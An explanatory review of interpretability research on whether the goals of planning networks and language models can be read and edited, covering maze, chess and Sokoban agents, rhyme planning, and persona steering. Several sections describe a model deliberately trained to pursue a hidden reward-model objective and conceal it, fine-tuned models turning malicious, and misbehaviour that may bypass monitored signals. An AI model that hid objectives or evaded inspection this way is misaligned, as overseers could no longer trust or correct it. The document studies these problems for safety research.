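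Redundant parts can still form a module, just as a liver is one organ even though many of its cells do the same thing. But retargeting such a module would mean changing all of it, and nobody knows how much of the network it includes. Any part of the cheese-seeking machinery that an edit misses will keep pulling the mouse towards the real cheese, like the hidden preference for water in the invented agent with 1,000 weights. Freezing the 11 channels' weights would have the same problem. The module's boundary is also unclear because the channels do more than track cheese. Swapping in values from a maze with the cheese in the same place shifted the move probabilities by 0.88% on average, compared with 0.60% for 11 channels chosen at random.

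### Where the cheese is, and whether to go there

Even a perfect version of this edit would have changed where the mouse goes but not what it pursues, just as someone who hears that their favourite restaurant has moved will go to the new address but still like the same food.

An edit to the invented agent can *move a represented target* by changing what the agent represents at a square, or *replace the objective* by changing the value it gives to a kind of thing. If people moved a represented coin, the agent would walk to an empty square, and they would have to repeat the edit in every new grid. If they replaced the objective, the agent would go after keys in every grid from then on.

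Another experiment by Mini and colleagues makes it fairly clear that the cheese channels hold the cheese's location rather than a general attraction to cheese. They recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector from the network's activations, the mouse usually behaved as if the cheese weren't there. But a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. A vector that held a general attraction to cheese should have worked wherever the cheese was. Adding the vector didn't make the mouse more attracted to cheese either.

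They made a second vector from two versions of a maze, one with a path reaching further into the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the mouse more strongly to the corner, often in other mazes too, so the effect is closer to a change of preference. Strangely, subtracting it had no effect. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. So they could shift the balance between two goals the network already had, but they didn't give it a third, such as finding the dead end furthest from the cheese.

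### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for something like a search process, rather than the goals that the maze study looked for. They studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program written by engineers, but examined only the network. It has 109 million parameters and chooses a move in a single pass. Without the search program, it still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

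The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could test whether the activations on the squares of future moves affect its choice of the current move. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version doesn't, each with one winning line of play. For each puzzle they made a slightly altered position, for instance with one piece added, in which Leela chose a different move. Then they copied the activations of a single square from the altered position into the original.

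The square where Leela's *second* move in the winning line would land mattered unusually much. In the layer with the clearest effect, copying that square's activations reduced the chance of the correct first move by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. The largest average effect among the other squares, excluding the first move's square and the altered square, was equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%. A simple formula could also identify the second move's landing square from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

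They also found one of the connections involved, an attention head that in many puzzles moves information from the landing square of the second move to that of the first. A single number, out of about 1.5 million such numbers, controls this transfer. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%.

Jenner and colleagues traced only one line of play per puzzle. They didn't test whether Leela compares several lines, which is what they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that Leela does consider several lines, and that it processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it does so varies a lot between positions.

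All this is good evidence that a network can learn to look ahead without anyone building that in. But the edits in Jenner and colleagues' study only disrupt the look-ahead. They show that the network relies on it, but they don't show whether it could be redirected toward a different goal.

### When the last layers overrule the look-ahead

Another complication for controlling a network through its search process is that an intermediate layer can have the winning move while the final output has a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found this in many puzzles by calculating which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped at each layer. Their selection rules gave 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. In 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution ended in checkmate.

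The network still looked ahead on the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on them, they found the same signs of look-ahead, though somewhat weaker. But the winning lines usually involved sacrificing a piece, and the late layers increasingly favoured safe moves. To test whether this preference caused the forgetting, they found a direction in activation space linked to how far the network's moves reduce the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way shortly before the output. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the modified network solved 519 that the original had missed and missed 129 that the original had solved, raising the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%.

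This edit does change something like a preference, and it improves the play. But like the corner vector in the maze, it adjusts a balance that training had already set up, here between caution and attack, and the network still plays to win.

For version 2, this result means that redirecting a search may not redirect the system. If someone gave the look-ahead a new target, the last layers could still override its answer with a move learned for the old target. Removing those layers would probably make the network play worse. In Sandmann and colleagues' tournament, the network's rating was 1670 when they read its move from the second-to-last layer, and 2268 when they used the whole network.

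### Playing to lose

None of these chess studies tried to replace a network's objective so that it played to lose. Always choosing the move Leela ranks last would lose plenty of games, but losing to an opponent who wants to win takes no skill. A fair test would use an opponent who is also trying to lose. Forcing that opponent to win takes calculation, so the network would have to use its look-ahead for a new purpose.

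Leela's network has a second output that predicts the result of the game, and the full engine's external search program uses this prediction to judge positions. If people flipped its sign, the program would look for defeats. But the objection to Stockfish applies here too, because the program would still start with the moves the network suggests for winning.

The network may have no single number to flip. The output that predicts the result is separate from the one that chooses the move, so reversing the prediction would not change the move. The two outputs also sometimes disagree. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network predicted a better result after the correct move than after the move it chose.

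### Pushing boxes

Planning is easier to see in Sokoban, where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a recurrent network that learns the game from rewards alone: 1 for each box on a target, 10 for finishing, and −0.1 for every step. In the most-studied version, three layers run three times before each move. The network solves more levels when forced to wait before its first move, which suggested that it was using the time to plan.

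*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used linear probes to look for the plans. For each square, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, and another predicted which direction the agent would next step onto it from. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes improved as the network had more time.

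Bush and colleagues tested whether the network used these routes by building levels with a short way and a long way to do the same thing. They pushed the activations along the short way towards "never" and added the first step of the long way. An edit counted as successful only if the agent took the long way and still solved the level. In the third layer, 98.8% of edits to the agent's own route succeeded, as did 80.6% of edits to a box's route. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

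The agent had to work out the rest of the long route itself, so the edit redirected its planning rather than just dictating a few moves. Still, the box ended up on a target either way, and the levels were simple ones made for the experiment.

### Edits that wear off

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter test on difficult standard levels. They also tried to edit more goal-like information, such as which target the agent would fill next. The table shows how well each probe decoded its information (F1 score, where 100 is perfect) and how often an edit changed the agent's action as intended. The last column counts successes more leniently. For box directions, it counts an edit as successful if any alternative worked without obviously getting the box stuck.

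| What they read and edited | Reading | Action followed, average | Action followed, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box's next push | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's next step from a square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The bottom row matters most for retargeting, and it has the worst result. The probe could partly read which target came next, but changing that reading had almost no effect. Perhaps the network plans a route without first choosing a target, so the next target is only a consequence of the route. Or the probe may have picked up signals that correlate with the choice of target but don't cause it.

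The successful edits often didn't last. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed that. This is expected when an edit changes a plan but not whatever produces plans. It is also why Wentworth wanted to change the target of the search itself.

### How the network builds a plan

In a follow-up paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) showed what produces the plans. They inspected all 96 channels in the network's hidden state and found that 59 hold planned paths. A strong activation at a square in a "push right" channel means the agent will push a box right if one reaches that square.

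Suppose a box is on the first square of a corridor and the target is on the fifth. The box has to be pushed right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. Simplifying a little, the plan develops like this:

1. Filters that respond to the picture of the level switch on "push right" at square 1, where the box starts, and at square 4, just before the target.
2. Other weights copy the activation one square forwards from the box, to square 2, and one square backwards from the target, to square 3. The two halves now meet.
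3. Signals from the target and the box stop the path from growing past them.

If a path runs into a wall, the wall produces a negative activation, which spreads back along the path and erases it. If a box has two possible routes, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

Knowing this made the edits more effective. Changing the box channels produced the intended action 86.3% of the time, and changing the channels that hold the immediate next action worked 99.7% of the time. This knowledge also let the team extend the network's abilities without changing its objective. The original network fails on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15 because its long paths fade out. Multiplying the weights that maintain the paths by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels up to 25 × 25.

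In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues thought, with low confidence, that the network was not doing search, because they had found no sign of it holding several plans at once and scoring them. The competing routes in the 2025 study supply much of what was missing. Taufeeque and colleagues now call the network an agentic *mesa-optimizer*, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained system that is itself an optimizer. This seems fair for the planning, but the scoring is less clear. Their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, mention only "sort of a value function", and in an earlier forum post, *Pacing Outside the Box*, the team doubted whether the network would behave as a utility maximizer.

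The network normally chooses short routes, as the penalty for each step would encourage. Taufeeque and colleagues started it off with two half-built routes, one 13 squares long and one 7. It chose the longer route when both lacked two squares, but the shorter one when the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter lacked two. The strength of a path's activation doesn't reflect its length. Short routes usually win only because they are finished sooner, so there is no stored preference for short routes to adjust.

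### A new place or a new purpose

The Sokoban planner does accept new target positions. Every level has its targets in different places, and the planned paths grow from wherever the targets are. Bush and colleagues even saw the network plan in levels with extra boxes and targets. This matches part of what version 2 predicts, which is that the same mechanism makes competent plans for new positions. People can supply those positions through the input picture, without examining or editing the network's internals.

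Changing what the network treats as a target would be difficult. The filters that start a path respond to the target's colour, and the signals that stop it also depend on targets. To make the network push boxes into corners instead, someone would have to rewrite these filters and signals in several layers. They would also have to undo what the network has learned about avoiding dead ends, because a box in a corner is stuck for good. Shah predicted this kind of difficulty, in which much of the skill is knowledge about how to reach the old goal.

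Eight of the network's channels mainly mark where the targets are, so they are the closest counterpart to the cheese channels in the maze. Taufeeque and colleagues report edits to planned paths and next actions, but not to these target channels. Editing the target channels might well redirect a box, but that too would only move a represented target. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), the team's announcement of the project, still presents changing what such a network pursues as a future aim. It describes the work as a first step towards detecting mesa-optimizers and modifying their goals.

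Researchers can move a represented target in the maze network, though only partly and more easily in some directions than others. None of the maze, chess or Sokoban studies replaced the objective with one that the network had never trained on. The Craftax experiment came closer, but it took the new weights from a copy of the agent already trained on the new reward. It therefore transferred the result of new training rather than pointing an existing search at a new goal.

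## Can the goals of a language model be read and changed from inside?

The agents in mazes and Sokoban learned what to pursue from rewards. A language model usually gets its task in words, and the task can differ in every conversation. Version 6 of the hope is only that people can read and change goal information inside such a model, whether or not that information is stored in a module.

How far an experiment supports version 6 depends on the answers to four questions:

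- Did the edit change a goal, or only a trait or style?
- Did the model keep its abilities?
- Did the effect last outside the prompts the researchers tested?
- Did other parts of the network compensate?

Goals and traits are easy to confuse. A goal determines what counts as success for an agent, while a trait such as sarcasm affects how the agent does almost anything. A sarcastic travel agent and a cheerful one can both be trying to find the cheapest flight.

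### Adding and removing a direction

The simplest way to find a direction in activation space is to run a model on two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as requests for rude answers and requests for polite ones. The direction v is the average activation on the first set minus the average on the second. If h is the list of activations in one layer, researchers can add the direction or remove it:

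add: h ← h + αv

remove: h ← h − (h·v / |v|²) v

Here α sets the strength, and h·v / |v|² measures how much of v is already present. Suppose a layer has two units, whose activations average (5, 6) on the rude prompts and (2, 2) on the polite ones, so v is (3, 4). If the current activations are (4, 3), adding half of v gives (5.5, 5). Removing v gives (1.12, −0.84), which is at right angles to v and so contains none of it. Making such changes while a model runs is called *activation steering*. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) points out that if a direction really controls a behaviour, adding it should produce the behaviour and removing it should suppress it.

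A direction that passes both tests is still not a module, because many parts of the model may set it and many others may respond to it. It is like the signal on a fire alarm's wire. Detectors in every room can trigger the signal, which may unlock doors, start sprinklers and call the fire brigade. Cutting the wire stops all of this, even though no single part of the building is responsible for dealing with fires.

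Anthropic found signals of this kind in its Claude models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which finds a direction for each word in a model's vocabulary. Increasing the model's activity along that direction makes it more likely, on average, to say the word now or later. These directions connect with the weights before and after them more broadly than other directions do, as expected if many parts of the network write and read these signals. The study offers no evidence that the rest of the network consists of self-contained modules.

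In one test, the researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The direction for "spider" was active although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping the amounts of "spider" and "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked on 54% of 50 questions in Claude Haiku 4.5, and on 70% in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent, so one edit can affect several processes at once. These edits changed what the model was reasoning about, but it was still trying to answer the question.

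### A rhyme chosen in advance

Some signals do represent something the model is working towards. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million *features*, many of which respond to something people can recognise, and traced how the features influence one another. Then they checked the results by editing the original model.

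In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit", but the edit did not work at any other position.

This comes close to retargeting, because the researchers changed only the target word at the end of the line and the model wrote the words leading up to it. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. But the model kept only part of its skill. One edited line, "And all the world is wet and green", makes sense but doesn't rhyme with the line before it, which ends in "fall". Choosing a target that rhymes avoids this problem. In Anthropic's later study, replacing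 "fight" with "light" changed "coming fight" to "morning light", which still rhymed with "night".

However, a planned rhyme lasts for one line, and editing it doesn't affect why the model is writing a poem. In Wentworth's terms, the edit changes a subproblem but not the outermost call. Lindsey and colleagues also found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

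### Auditing a hidden objective

Lasting goals are harder to study because nobody knows for certain what goals an ordinary language model has, so Marks and colleagues deliberately gave a model one. Developers often train language models using a *reward model*, a second network that scores answers. Marks and colleagues trained their model on fictional documents about the biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to satisfy some of these biases and to keep quiet about doing so. The model also began to satisfy biases it had not been trained to satisfy, which suggests that it had learned a general aim rather than a list of habits.

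Lindsey and colleagues found a feature inside this model that represents the biases. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the topic, but in only one of 100 cases when they presented the same text without the conversation format. They then suppressed this feature and several related ones.

| What the model did | Before | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a poem with a verse about the poem | about 48% | about 12% |
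| Told someone who asked about law schools to call 911 if they saw a crime | 42% | 6% |
| Told the same person to vote | 56% | 0% |

This is the best evidence here that an edit can weaken something like a goal, since the same features drove several different behaviours, including two the model had not been trained on. But Lindsey and colleagues didn't give the model a new objective, and they tested only a few prompts. They also knew what they were looking for, unlike people auditing an ordinary model.

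A fourth behaviour suggests that training can give a goal more than one route to the output. The model had been trained to recommend chocolate, and it named chocolate as the best ingredient for a soup. Most of the push towards this answer came from general cooking features and did not pass through the features for the biases. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", but examining only those features would have missed most of the cause.

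The Jacobian lens has a similar limitation. The researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and, while it read the accompanying request, replaced its internal signal for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named a French author, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Well-practised processes can evidently work without these signals. The lens did reveal "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to score highly with reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent research, reports that outsiders have replicated the study's core claims on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. It also notes that the researchers concede that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the signals entirely.

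### Toxic personas

Most research on steering concerns a model's character rather than its goals. A typical example is the *persona vectors* that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait and automatically finds the difference in average activations between answers that show the trait and answers that don't. Developers can subtract the vector to suppress the trait, or monitor it to see whether training has changed the model's character. Later researchers made ten such vectors, two for each of the "Big Five" personality traits, and combined them by addition. Such a vector can make a model more agreeable without giving it an outcome to pursue.

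Traits can still matter a great deal for safety. In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered *emergent misalignment* when they fine-tuned language models (trained them a little further) on code with security flaws. The models began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, investigated what causes emergent misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a dictionary of 2.1 million. They picked the 1,000 directions whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misbehaviour most strongly. The strongest was a "toxic persona" direction, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable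 characters.

Adding this direction to the original GPT-4o made it misbehave, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed their misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues limited the strength of these interventions so that at most 10% of the answers were incoherent. The direction was also useful for detection, because it became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the model still scored 0% on their test for misaligned answers.

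The ten directions don't look like a single malicious goal. The toxic persona led to more illegal suggestions but not to more factual errors, while a direction for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the misbehaviour to 0.1%, so repairing the model didn't require editing its internals.

Steering has had mixed success in other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models with publicly available weights in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering a single feature could raise the rate of misbehaviour in aligned models to as much as 62%, or bring misaligned models almost back to normal.

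The repair was less complete in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), which applied an honesty direction to a version of Llama-3.3-70B that had been misaligned by training on risky financial advice. The steered model was more honest than the original, but it still gave misaligned answers 20% to 25% of the time, down from 40.7%. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) found that steering agents that work with images lowered their misalignment score from 71 to 50, while fine-tuning them on harmless data lowered it to 41.

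### When the edit comes too late

The timing of an edit can matter more than its direction. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) ran the same answers through Qwen2.5-14B, a model with about 14 billion weights, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The differences in the model's activations between the two runs gave a small set of persona directions, which existed before any harmful fine-tuning.

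| Treatment | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Same, with the persona directions removed throughout | 0.0% |
| Same, with random directions removed throughout | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, but persona directions added at the highest usable strength | 45.4% |

Removing the directions during training prevented the misbehaviour entirely. But it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the edit affected more than the misbehaviour. Removing the same directions after fine-tuning, while the model was writing its answers, eliminated only 36% of the misbehaviour.

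Nadaf also tried to make the removal permanent by editing the weights. Afterwards, about 97% of the signal reappeared in the directions the edit was meant to clear, and bringing the misbehaviour back took no more steering than before. The edit evidently hadn't changed whatever produces the signal.

Training can also work against an edit. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt, who steered a smaller model away from the persona direction during fine-tuning instead of removing it. Misbehaviour rose from 24% to 51%. They attribute the rise to training compensating for the constant push. They ran each condition only once, but a frozen goal module would face the same danger.

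### Twenty turns later

Researchers usually test steering on single answers, but a goal should persist through a long task. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested how well several methods kept Qwen3-8B's replies fluent and related to a chosen concept in 20-turn conversations.

| Method | Successful replies at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a standard difference-of-averages direction | 36% | 10% |
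| Best earlier steering method | 52% | 37% |
| Written instruction | 91% | 71% |

The standard steering method failed largely because the model got stuck repeating itself. A new method from the same study did better than the written instruction by the twentieth turn, so steering does not necessarily weaken as a conversation goes on. But staying close to a concept is much easier than pursuing a goal as circumstances change.

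Some brief edits have lasting effects because the model's later words depend on its earlier ones. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) steered a model only at the last token of the prompt. The model began its answer with "Sorry" and then continued to refuse without further steering. Steering for longer gave slightly more control but reduced the model's general ability more.

Other edits fade because the network counteracts them. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models that recover partway through a steered answer, sometimes by openly starting again. Disabling features associated with self-correction reduced these restarts by 25%, so other parts of the network must contribute too. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) suggests that models recover because later layers tend to pull disturbed activations back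 towards patterns that occur naturally. An edit may therefore have little effect unless it is strong enough to move the activations to a different natural pattern.

The right steering strength also depends on the setting. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) steered models to refuse requests or to stop refusing them, first in chat and then as agents using tools. One model needed stronger steering as an agent, and three needed weaker steering. A strength that works in chat could therefore be too weak or too disruptive when the same model acts as an agent.

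Even a well-tuned edit rarely changes only one behaviour. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three models and found that steering one behaviour often shifts many others. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared steering with written instructions on two models and found that steering offered no better balance between the intended effect and side effects on either model.

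### An agent with a map in text

Few studies have looked for goals inside language models that are acting as agents. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the model GPT-OSS-20B a grid written as text and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. They trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. On 11 × 11 grids, a small neural-network probe identified 75.7% of the squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The neural-network probe's best guess for the goal was, on average, less than two steps from the right square, even on 15 × 15 grids.

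The prompt gives the goal's location, so finding it in the activations isn't very informative. The reconstructed maps are more interesting because they helped explain the agent's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. Some of these matches will be due to chance, since there are only four possible moves, but this is the kind of prediction that version 6 requires.

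After the model had reasoned about its move in writing, the probe's accuracy at reading the map fell from 75% to 60%, while the next move became easier to read. Someone monitoring an agent's goal might therefore find it at one moment and miss it shortly afterwards.

Editing was much less successful. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the agent's moves only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it answers. Replacing every layer where the model reads the grid is much like showing it another grid. And as with the cheese in the maze network, moving the goal square would change where the agent goes, but its goal would still be to reach that square.

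Real agents also drift from their goals during long tasks, for example by continuing to research a topic after they have learned enough. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains a second model to monitor the agent and intervene when it drifts. The second model reads the goal and a record of the agent's work, so the method doesn't require finding the goal in the agent's activations.

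### Is a prompt already a way to retarget a model?

The success of written instructions suggests that language models already have much of what version 2 predicts. The same model can plan a holiday, repair a program or argue either side of a debate, depending on the prompt. Something inside the model must use the description of a task to direct the model's skills towards that task. If so, people can retarget the model by typing, without knowing where this process is or how it works.

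The grid agent supports this argument. It did equally well when Arghal and colleagues rotated the grid or swapped the start and the goal. When they blocked the way with a locked door and told the agent in its instructions that a key would open it, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. It could evidently set itself a subgoal to achieve the goal in its prompt.

But none of this explains why the model follows the prompt. A contractor who builds whatever clients ask for might do it for the money, for the pleasure of building or to get a look inside their houses. Clients would see the same work in each case until the contractor's aim conflicted with theirs. The model with the hidden objective also wrote poems and answered questions on request, but it used each request to seek a high score from a reward model. The prompt may therefore set only a subproblem within a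 larger goal that training has already set.

The grid agent also departed from its prompt in smaller ways. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left a useless key in the grid, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of attempts. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key in 67% of attempts. The researchers suspect the model learned from its training text that keys usually help players progress in games.

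People who expect prompts to be enough often disagree with those who don't about what a language model is. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog contrasts the view that AI systems are like alien creatures with learned goals with the view that they are more like digital humans. On the first view, a model might follow prompts only as long as doing so serves a goal that nobody has seen. On the second, it may follow them because the helpful character it has learned to play would do so, and people would need to inspect that character. A model is equally likely to follow ordinary prompts in either case, so to tell the two apart, researchers would have to look inside the model or test it where following the prompt conflicts with the goal they suspect.

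### Nanda's turn to pragmatic aims

Many interpretability researchers no longer expect to understand a whole model well enough to do what Wentworth had in mind. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once hoped for nearly that level of understanding. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious version of the project "probably dead" and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking.

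Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains the team's change of direction. The team now chooses problems that matter for safety instead of trying to reverse-engineer networks, and it measures progress on *proxy tasks*, stand-ins that researchers can already score. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only if these fail. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, given the day after the post appeared, presented the change as a way to have more impact. In the interview for 80,000 Hours, Nanda called probes a "really boring technique" that works, and argued for a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence.

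Lindsey and colleagues, whose work is closer to the older ambition, report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they warn that it could easily miss computations that matter for safety. Almost every prompt they examined involved several mechanisms working in parallel, which is a serious problem for finding every part of a goal but less of a problem for finding a warning sign.

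Critics of the pragmatic approach think it gives up too much. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if researchers judge interpretability methods against simpler ones that never look inside the model, the work that survives will be what scores well rather than what produces understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* added that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful.

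The critics have a point about hidden goals, because a proxy task needs a known answer, and researchers know a hidden goal for certain only when they planted it themselves. A method could do well on planted goals and still miss those that develop naturally. But the deeper methods the critics favor would also need some test of whether they had found the right goal.

### How much of version 6 holds up?

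Researchers have fairly good evidence that they can read information about goals inside a language model. They have found signals for a planned rhyme, a hidden objective and a malicious persona, and editing those signals changed what the models did. But failing to find a signal is weak evidence that a model lacks the goal, because practised behaviour can bypass the signals that researchers know how to read.

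The evidence that goals can be changed is weaker. Researchers can replace a target that lasts for one line of a poem, and they can suppress a lasting objective or trait that they have already identified. None of these experiments replaced a lasting objective with a different one and then checked that the model pursued the new one competently through a long task.

Anthropic came closest by combining training with inspection. Its researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, but not to behave differently when uninterrupted. The model's dishonesty score on a fabrication test still fell from 0.25 to 0.07, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*. When the researchers removed the signals that this training had implanted, the score rose to 0.22. So people can put principles into a model, find them in its activations and confirm that they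 affect its behaviour. This supports version 6, but the researchers made the change by training the model and used the internal signals to check it.
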